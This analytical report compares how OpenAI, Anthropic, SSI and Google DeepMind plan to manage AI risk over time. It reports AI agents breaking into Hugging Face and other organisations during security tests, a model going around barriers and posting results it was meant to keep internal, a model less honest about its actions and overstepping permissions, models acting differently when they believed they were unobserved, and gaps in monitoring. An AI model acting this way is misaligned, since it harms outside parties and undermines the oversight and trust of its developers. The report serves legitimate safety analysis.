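OpenAI said the first interruption had reinforced its belief in iterative deployment. Earlier models had given up when they met a barrier, but the new one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI's existing controls judged one action at a time, so they missed sequences in which every step looked acceptable but the result was not. After adding safeguards, the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and judged the rest to be minor. Replaying is an imperfect test because a model doesn't always misbehave in the same way twice.

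Three of the premises held up fairly well here, since staff saw the failures, the harm was slight, and the lessons improved the next version of the safeguards. One held up badly. The step was larger than the company's tests assumed, so what it had learned from less persistent models gave it little warning. There was also a small sign of how harm can become irreversible, when the model publicly posted a research result it should have shared only inside the company. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already used the result. The result was harmless, but nobody could have taken back a dangerous one either.

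OpenAI's conclusion is also a little too convenient, because only serious harm during the trial could have counted against its approach. If its tests had caught the failures, that would have supported careful step-by-step testing. The tests missed them, and the company took this as proof that deployment reveals problems that tests don't.

In the same month, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation caused serious harm by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, the day it published its reassuring post. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. The failure did not involve a release, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did.

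OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. In the post, the company announced the two-week pause and explained why its largest run remained on hold. Altman presented the measures as keeping an old promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. The 2023 promise went further, since it concerned a significant change to continuous deployment, but OpenAI was releasing Astra about two weeks after announcing these measures.

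A pause alone is weak evidence of whether a company expects the danger to end. OpenAI had just had to explain an attack on another firm and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and any company in that position might pause to limit the legal and reputational damage. The terms for restarting are better evidence. A developer that was waiting for someone to solve alignment would resume when research had produced some result, but OpenAI resumed when it had secured particular environments and gathered more evidence about particular models. It went on training while its chief scientist considered the problem unsolved. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warned how hard it is to keep such systems aligned. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue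 responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Commercial pressure would have pushed OpenAI to restart quickly whatever it assumed about future risk, which weakens this evidence. It is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. In 2023 OpenAI promised a similar share of a different total to Superalignment, a four-year project, but monitoring needs computing power for as long as the models run. OpenAI hopes that future models will be so well aligned that they never trigger the safeguards against misaligned behaviour, but it would still have to keep the safeguards running to check that this remained true.

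### What one model teaches about the next

Lessons seemed to carry over to Astra. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

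In late September OpenAI scrapped the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what they had allowed. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, and Mowshowitz quotes its account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The improvement didn't last from one model to the next, even though the same company built both within a short time of each other. This counts against the fourth premise but is more favorable to the second, because OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before any customer did.

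OpenAI gave up less by shelving the model than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than a month, and OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Commercial reasons can be enough for a company to cancel a flawed product, so the decision didn't require a view about the future of AI.

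The September pause, which began when a research model gained limited access to the internet, ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts its length at eleven days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and repaired the weaknesses they found. The company reported all this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had disclosed weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

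The monitoring gap matters, even if it is small, because iterative deployment depends on noticing failures and OpenAI notices most of them through monitoring. If agents can act without a record, a month with no reported failures may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody saw it.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of AI capability.

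The early guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and store agents' activity logs where nobody can alter them. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal or external deployment.

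This proposal would start the checks much earlier. OpenAI's 2025 statement described learning mainly from systems in use, but the company now wants evidence before the next stretch of training. That is closer to MIRI's view that training itself can be dangerous. However, MIRI's treaty would prohibit large runs until the world lifted the ban, while a safety case would allow one run and the next would need a new safety case. Aviation regulators certify each type of aircraft in the same way, and nobody expects certification to end.

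OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. It now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. It bases that judgement on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so the restriction could end one day. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

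Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until the industry has shared safety standards. Altman has also endorsed Anthropic's call to pace frontier AI development. Both positions treat slowdowns as temporary, but the danger would continue after they ended, because somebody would have to apply the standards to every later model and revise them as the models changed.

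### Money for resilience and a date for automated research

In his 2026 principles, Altman extends iterative deployment from OpenAI to society as a whole. He writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, and that society has to come to terms with each new level of capability before the next. His examples are medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, in case AI makes it easier to create new ones, and using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He promises that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, will make significant use of its resources for this work. The Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience combined in October 2025.

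OpenAI's spending on resilience is only moderate evidence that it expects the danger to keep returning, because broad defences against disease and cyberattack would also be useful during a short dangerous period, and they help the company's reputation either way. Altman's description of the future is stronger evidence. He expects "periods" in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. The plural suggests he expects to stop and restart more than once.

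The one date left in OpenAI's plans is March 2028, by which the company aims to have an automated AI researcher (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). Superalignment had also hoped to automate research, but it meant to use its researcher to solve alignment. The new target is a level of capability. Reaching it could end the risk only if the automated researcher then solved alignment for good, and OpenAI gives no date for that.

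An automated researcher could also undermine the case for a series of releases. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a developer may go from one model to a much stronger one in the time it now takes to study the first. Progress could remain continuous but be too fast for anyone to learn from it. OpenAI recognised this danger in 2023, when it wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. But a company that keeps its own steps small can't stop a rival from taking larger ones. Pachocki's essay covers the pacing of self-improving AI, and he wants governments to make international coordination on AI development a priority.

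## Anthropic's race to the top: raising standards until a transition is over

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells the Claude AI models and hopes to make its rivals more careful by competing with them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top".

### How one company's standards are supposed to spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The mechanism has four steps.

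1. Stay at or near the frontier. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A leading company also has more influence over its rivals, though Amodei thinks that a company in second place still has some.
2. Adopt a safety practice that costs something. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), puts their cost at close to 5% of the expense of running some models.
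3. Succeed commercially anyway, so that rivals can't argue that nobody can afford to be careful. Amodei points out that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year in which it openly disagreed with government policy on AI.
4. Let other people spread the practice. Rivals can copy published safety methods, and the public can use published risk reports to judge the whole industry. Job applicants, customers and journalists add pressure.

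Amodei's main example of the last step is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

A rival has a selfish reason to copy a practice only if the recruits, customers and reputation it gains are worth more than the practice costs. Suppose classifiers would cost a company $500 million a year and bring in $200 million worth of business and talent. The company would have no selfish reason to add them, even if they would prevent an attack that did society far more than $500 million in damage.

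Amodei accepts this limit. Only some other companies have installed classifiers, and he worries that companies will remove them to save money. He calls this a problem that no company can solve alone. He also writes that the worst developers can endanger everybody however good the best ones are, and that the only solution is legislation. The race to the top therefore also depends on governments making the good practices compulsory. Anthropic supported two such state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose how they handle safety.

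### What the mechanism leaves open

The race to the top is an account of how standards might rise, but it doesn't cover when the danger ends. The strategy would make sense whether someone expected researchers to solve alignment within ten years or expected AI to need inspectors for as long as aircraft do.

Anthropic's stated aim doesn't settle whether AI risk ends either. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without Anthropic would be 20%, and the example the company sets cuts it by a quarter, to 15%. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If the extra speed raises the risk by a third, it returns to 20%, with no net reduction. Even if the good effect is larger, Anthropic could meet its aim every year while the risk stayed high, because the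 aim is only to make the risk lower than it would be without the company.

His language is ambiguous in the same way. He calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests that the worst danger will pass but leaves open whether some danger will remain. He also writes that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small". That would practically end the danger if he means the total risk over the whole future. If he means the risk in each year, that risk would also have to keep falling, because small yearly risks add up.

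The January essay calls creating thinking machines the "hardest and final challenge" that a technological species faces. "Final" could mean that the species is safe once it passes the challenge, or that the challenge never ends. The rest of the essay mostly supports the first reading.

### The documents that imply an end

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It divided the possibilities into three groups:

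- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. People still have to deal with misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic expected to be most useful in the intermediate scenarios, by finding safe training methods and sharing them. If a pessimistic scenario proved true, Anthropic would collect evidence of this and warn governments and other institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In "near-pessimistic" scenarios, everyone might concentrate on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

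Anthropic's strategy is to manage AI risk temporarily, at least the risk from misaligned AI. In its optimistic scenarios that risk hardly exists, and in its intermediate ones research removes it. Only the pessimistic scenarios require a ban that somebody has to enforce for as long as people could break it.

The plan depends on finding out which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed, because a deceptive model can pass the same tests as an aligned one. Suppose an aligned model passes a set of tests 95% of the time and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. After a pass, someone who began with even odds should be only about 51% confident that the model is aligned.

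Anthropic's best hope of telling the two apart was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which it thought could make a nearly impossible task "merely very difficult". By January 2026 the difficulty had appeared in practice. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release tests as tests, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it no longer believed it was being evaluated.

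Anthropic's political thinking also has an end point. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls that his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagined a civilisation that had dealt with the risks of AI and reached adulthood. In the 2024 essay, he hoped that a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI and turn it into a lasting advantage. In the later essay, he argues that a dominant coalition could contain authoritarian states and limit their abuse of AI. He also fears a runaway lead because each generation of AI can help to design the next, so the country that is ahead when this process takes off may stay ahead.

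This comes closer to a decisive exit than anything else in Anthropic's documents, because a victory in one period might settle who holds power for a very long time. Unlike MIRI's pivotal act, it relies on many companies and governments, and the coalition would have to keep containing its opponents afterwards.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy, which Amodei and the RAND Corporation call "entente", as fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. An obvious weakness is that a lead helps the coalition only if the coalition can control the AI it builds. Amodei acknowledges a real conflict between taking the time to build AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states.

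*The Adolescence of Technology* covers five dangers, and they don't all end the same way. The last column of the table gives the ending that the essay's argument implies for each.

| Danger | Main defences | Implied ending |
|---|---|---|
| AI turns against people | Better training, interpretability, monitoring, disclosure, laws | Researchers learn to train and check models reliably |
| Individuals use AI to kill on a huge scale | Safeguards on models, screening of orders for synthetic genes, vaccines | None until defence overtakes attack |
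| Governments or companies seize power | Controls on chip exports, limits on surveillance, an international taboo | A democratic lead may settle the contest between states; abuse at home needs lasting limits |
| Mass unemployment and extreme wealth | Better data, taxes, philanthropy | People redesign the economy during a transition |
| Unforeseen effects of very fast progress | Help from trustworthy AI | None |

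Amodei expects the barrier to mass destruction to keep falling unless people take countermeasures, and he sees biology as the worst case because a disease spreads by itself while a vaccine needs organisation. He sounds as if he expects this danger to need managing indefinitely, but he writes about misaligned AI and the contest between states as if the next few years will be decisive. In his picture, adulthood is a time when the worst is over and the remaining dangers are manageable.

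### The promise to pause

Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed. The company gave up a chance to be first, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic feared speeding up the race. It is weak evidence about whether Anthropic expected the danger to end, because someone who expected it to last forever would fear a race just as much.

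In the 2023 document, Anthropic said it would publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It did so that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises as a list of extra safeguards that apply as models reach set levels of capability and risk. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

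By mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons, so under the policy the company released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter level of protection. Increasingly strict levels suit a long series of models, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way. But a company that expected the series to end with AI risk solved would also need rules for the models released before then.

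Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the old promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

The change is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects in the long run, because the exception makes sense whether or not a decisive period is close. If one is, it matters a great deal who leads during it, and a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. A month earlier, Amodei had written that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If rounds of standards continue indefinitely, a company that falls behind still loses influence over each new one. Anthropic also had customers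 and investors to keep.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is evidence about how well the race to the top works. The promise was the most demanding practice that Anthropic had offered for others to copy. If its main rivals had made and kept the same promise, Anthropic would have had less reason to withdraw it.

The company paused some work a few months later anyway. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). That is enough time to repair a test environment but far too little to solve alignment, so the pause, like OpenAI's that summer, is consistent with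 either expecting AI risk to end or expecting to manage it forever.

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gave no test for reaching that conclusion. The 2023 document was stricter about uncertainty. It said the company should always act as if the situation might be pessimistic unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Under that standard, Anthropic has to show that safe AI is probably possible, even if its critics can't prove that it's impossible.

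### What an extra year or two could buy

In January 2026 Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. He saw a way to slow it only slightly. Democratic countries could set authoritarian ones back a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment. The democracies could then use that time to build AI more carefully, as long as they still finished comfortably ahead.

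A buffer of this kind is useful mainly to someone who expects a transition, because it lasts only a few years and can be used only once. Someone who expected every future generation of AI to be as dangerous as the first would need a new buffer each time. Support for export controls could also have other explanations, since they handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors and many American politicians want them for military reasons.

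By September, Amodei's position had hardened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and he gave two reasons.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. In January, Amodei thought it might be only a year or two before one generation of AI could build the next by itself.

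The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as poorly aligned might take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also asked all frontier developers to act as if the incident had happened to them.

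Others had raised the idea before him. In July, a staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. Because the letter asked only for preparation, the debate that followed was about when a slowdown would be wise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people grew more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board during months of training.

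Amodei saw little sense in the pause some people demanded in 2023, because he didn't know what researchers would have done with the time. He wrote that studying the alignment of those early models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from models that "an extra year or two" before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more reliable operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. If powerful AI was one or two years away, as he had thought possible in January, such a delay might double the time left.

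A delay of that length is enough only if several things are true:

- There is a critical level of capability, and a year before it is worth more than a year after it.
- What researchers learn from today's models still holds for the models that reach that level.
- The remaining work takes roughly as long as the delay.
- Nobody less careful uses the delay to get ahead.

The first of these is the best clue to whether he assumes AI risk will end. If each new generation of models brought the danger back, a single two-year delay would postpone later models without making the next one easier to handle. Amodei's request makes more sense if he expects researchers to learn something during the delay that makes every later model safer. This is only moderate evidence, since he may have asked for a short delay because he thought nobody would grant a long one.

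A numerical example illustrates the third condition. Suppose critical capabilities are two years away and a slowdown would add two more. One person gives alignment a 40% chance of taking less than two years, a 40% chance of taking two to four, and a 20% chance of taking longer. For this person, the delay raises the chance that researchers finish in time from 40% to 80%. Another person gives the first two outcomes a 25% chance each and thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment will take decades. For this person, the delay raises the chance of finishing in time from 25% to 50%, which leaves a 50% chance that researchers don't finish in time.

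The second person might still support Amodei's plan. Assume that the short delay is certain if people campaign for it, that a halt of several decades would always be long enough, and that a failed campaign for the long halt would produce no delay at all. If *q* is the chance of winning the long halt, asking for it gives a chance of success of

*q* + 0.25 × (1 − *q*),

which exceeds 50% only if *q* is above one third. Somebody who gives even odds to alignment taking decades can therefore prefer a delay of two years without contradicting themselves. If the short delay also has only an even chance of happening, the long halt becomes the better campaign once *q* passes one sixth. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice depends on politics as well as on the difficulty of alignment.

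If alignment turns out to need thirty years, Anthropic plans to sound an alarm, but its chief executive, Amodei, doubts that the world could act on it. In 2023 the company wrote that a near-pessimistic world might have to halt AI progress while researchers caught up. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that authoritarian states would keep going if the democracies stopped, and that nobody could enforce an agreement on them. In November he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable.

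His January essay partly answers this. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would one day be justified, if people had better evidence of a specific and imminent danger. Such evidence might make a halt politically possible, but it would have to arrive in time, and Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology* questioned the essay's pessimism about politics. The reader asked how anyone could know that further efforts to warn Americans would achieve little, or that rival countries would refuse a slowdown if a coalition seriously bargained for one, since nobody had made such an offer.

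The first reactions to the September essay supported Amodei's doubts. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China dismissed the proposal as part of a "Cold War playbook". China had reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wanted to combine cooperation on safety with tighter limits on China's access to chips. Those limits create his buffer, but they also make China, the country he most needs to persuade, less willing to cooperate.

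### Evaluators who stay

The September plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wants them because, although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

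This part of the plan is more consistent with managing AI risk indefinitely than the delay is. Bank supervision has no end date because banks keep taking risks. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei also calls the evaluators "permanent". Someone who expected alignment research to end the danger soon might still want inspectors in the meantime, but would have less reason to call them permanent.

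Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made this commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for the sale, and that companies calling for slower progress were still raising money to build stronger AI. A promise of independent inspection may reassure investors, but it also gives outsiders a way to embarrass the company, so a firm that wanted only good publicity could have made a safer promise.

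By November, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Amodei then proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Amodei described several voluntary measures at Anthropic as first steps towards these principles. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), Mowshowitz reads the list as a minimum and notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption, a federal law that would override stricter state rules.

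Assessments, audits and resident inspectors are standard in industries that people expect to remain hazardous. A government might lift the speed limits once researchers understood self-improving AI, or keep them indefinitely, as it does on roads. Together, the proposals suggest that Amodei expects a short period of exceptional danger, which justifies slowing down, followed by a long period of ordinary supervision.

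### Whether the rivals followed

Anthropic's 2023 strategy document, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, hardly explained why other companies would imitate Anthropic. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, complained in his notes on the document that it didn't discuss whether or why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. He also found nothing about the strong incentives for Anthropic's own founders, funders and staff to go faster. Amodei's later account of recruits and customers partly answers the complaint about rivals, but most of the evidence for that account comes from Amodei.

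Other companies have clearly copied Anthropic in some ways. Amodei writes that they have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. The method also makes products better behaved and easier to sell, so rivals had a commercial reason to adopt it. Classifiers that guard against biological weapons mostly benefit people who aren't customers, and rivals' record of adopting them is mixed.

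Safety frameworks are harder to interpret. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. It may have been following Anthropic, but the British government had also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, so both companies were under the same pressure. Laws now add to that pressure, as OpenAI's separate document for California and the European Union shows.

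Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of a rival responding quickly to Anthropic, which had made some sacrifice by going first. Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman praised the idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, Outlook India reported. But OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also had its own reason to do so, because it needed outsiders to vouch for its repairs after the Hugging Face attack.

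The rest of the plan had less support. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, briefly endorsed Amodei's essay, then added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address what worries Amodei most, the use of AI to improve AI, because that happens inside the company.

Mowshowitz doubts that the race to the top is worthwhile even when it works. In his December essay, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to influence standards, which encourages others to race for both superintelligence and better standards. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival that copied them all would still be unsafe, and everyone would have reached dangerous systems sooner. He adds that Amodei's admission weakens the case for leading, since a company can raise others'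 standards from second place.

Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect is real and usually helpful. He worries, though, that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

Amodei replies to critics of this kind by pointing to Anthropic's record. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its history supports the strategy despite many mistakes. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. The record can show whether the company is sincere, but not whether it has made the industry safer, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

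Amodei's growing interest in legislation suggests that he doesn't expect companies imitating each other to be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If new laws take years and AI improves in months, companies have to rely on voluntary standards during the period he considers most dangerous. Those standards protect the public only if every company that can build dangerous AI adopts them.

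## Safe Superintelligence and Google DeepMind: one release or continuous steps

A month after leaving OpenAI, where he had co-led the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company with a single planned product. Hetzner (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead plans on AI improving in steps small enough to test one after another. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns a stake in Safe Superintelligence.

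### What a straight shot assumes

In its founding statement of June 2024, Safe Superintelligence calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product". It treats safety and capabilities as technical problems that scientific breakthroughs can solve, and plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It says its business model protects this work from short-term commercial pressure.

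SSI's plan makes sense only if researchers can establish that a superintelligence is safe before anyone outside the company uses it, so their tests must work on a system more capable than they are. The plan also assumes that they would learn little from the public's use of weaker systems that they couldn't learn in the laboratory. Finally, it assumes that the first safe system matters more than those that follow, because otherwise SSI would need a plan for the second.

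SSI's statement doesn't claim that the danger ends when the product is ready. Unlike MIRI's pivotal act, the plan includes nothing to stop a careless rival from releasing an unsafe superintelligence a year later. SSI's system might defend people against it, the rival might copy SSI's methods, or somebody might use SSI's system to shut the rival down. The company doesn't choose between these outcomes, and its "straight shot" to safe superintelligence would end the danger only if one of them followed.

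### Money, secrecy and no products

SSI's early conduct matched the statement. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, relayed in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, the company said it would release nothing until it had developed superintelligence. It discouraged its roughly twenty employees from mentioning SSI on LinkedIn, and job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering the office. Investors were nevertheless putting in about $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation.

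SSI has an obvious commercial reason for secrecy. Sutskever had told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb", and a small company with a new idea would want to hide it from rivals with far more computing power. MIRI worried that publishing its research might help people build dangerous AI, but Sutskever has not given that reason for SSI's secrecy.

The lack of a product isn't unusual either. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 AI research laboratories founded over two years, which together had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, so most had no product even though they hadn't promised a straight shot to superintelligence.

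Sutskever also gives a practical reason for selling nothing. By late 2025 SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its main rivals. But those rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers, and also need salespeople, engineers and researchers to work on product features. He argues that the gap in research spending is therefore much smaller. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

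SSI's promise to sell nothing before superintelligence is better evidence of its assumption than its lack of a product. Most young companies keep the option of selling something simpler if their main project takes too long. SSI publicly gave up that option, at least for a while.

### Why Sutskever changed his mind

In November 2025 Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot, and he answered "Maybe." Sutskever gives reasons on both sides in the published conversation, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*.

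He still saw an advantage in staying out of the market, where competing companies have to make difficult trade-offs. He gave two reasons the plan might change. The first, which he called pragmatic, was that superintelligence might take a long time. The second was that he thought it valuable for the best AI to be out in the world, where people could see it.

He compared imagining future AI to imagining old age. Young people can talk about being frail but find it hard to imagine, and he thought even most AI researchers have the same difficulty with very powerful systems. Reading an essay about such a system affects people much less than watching one work, so he placed more importance than before on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He added that this change might affect SSI's plans.

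OpenAI justifies iterative deployment mainly by what it teaches developers about their models, while Sutskever emphasizes what it teaches everyone else about AI. He predicted that as systems became visibly powerful, fierce competitors would cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". This partly came true in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work. But much of the alarm came from the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no release, so people can evidently learn that AI is powerful in worse ways than through releases.

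Patel also argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to it would include a gradual release. The plans differ in what a company releases first.

He also now described the product as a learner rather than a finished mind. He imagined something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but ignorant, that would learn to be a doctor or a programmer on the job. This makes it much harder to settle safety before release. If a hospital used the system for a year after SSI had tested it thoroughly, the system would have learned a great deal that nobody had tested. Either SSI would have to show in advance that no amount of learning will corrupt the system's goals, or somebody would have to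 keep checking the system after release.

### What he expects after the first superintelligence

Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time, so one safe system would not be enough. He wants the first *N* of them to care about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel, and thinks things could then go well "at least for quite some time".

This condition is more demanding than the founding statement implied. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of getting their system's goals right, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The real chances would not be independent. Sutskever expects companies to converge on similar alignment strategies, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

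Patel doubted that care for sentient life was the right goal, because most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, with humans a small minority. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted to limit the power of the strongest systems, perhaps by agreement, but did not know how.

He worried about the long run even if things started well, because political arrangements don't last. He considered a world in which everyone has an AI that earns money and argues politics on their behalf. People would read and approve its reports without taking part themselves, which he called precarious. His answer, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become partly AI through a much more advanced brain implant, so that they would understand whatever their AI understood.

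So Sutskever looks for a stable end state, but expects it to come some time after the first safe superintelligence. In this report's terms, he expects temporary management from the first release until people merge with AI. He does not say when the merger would happen or who would keep the peace until then.

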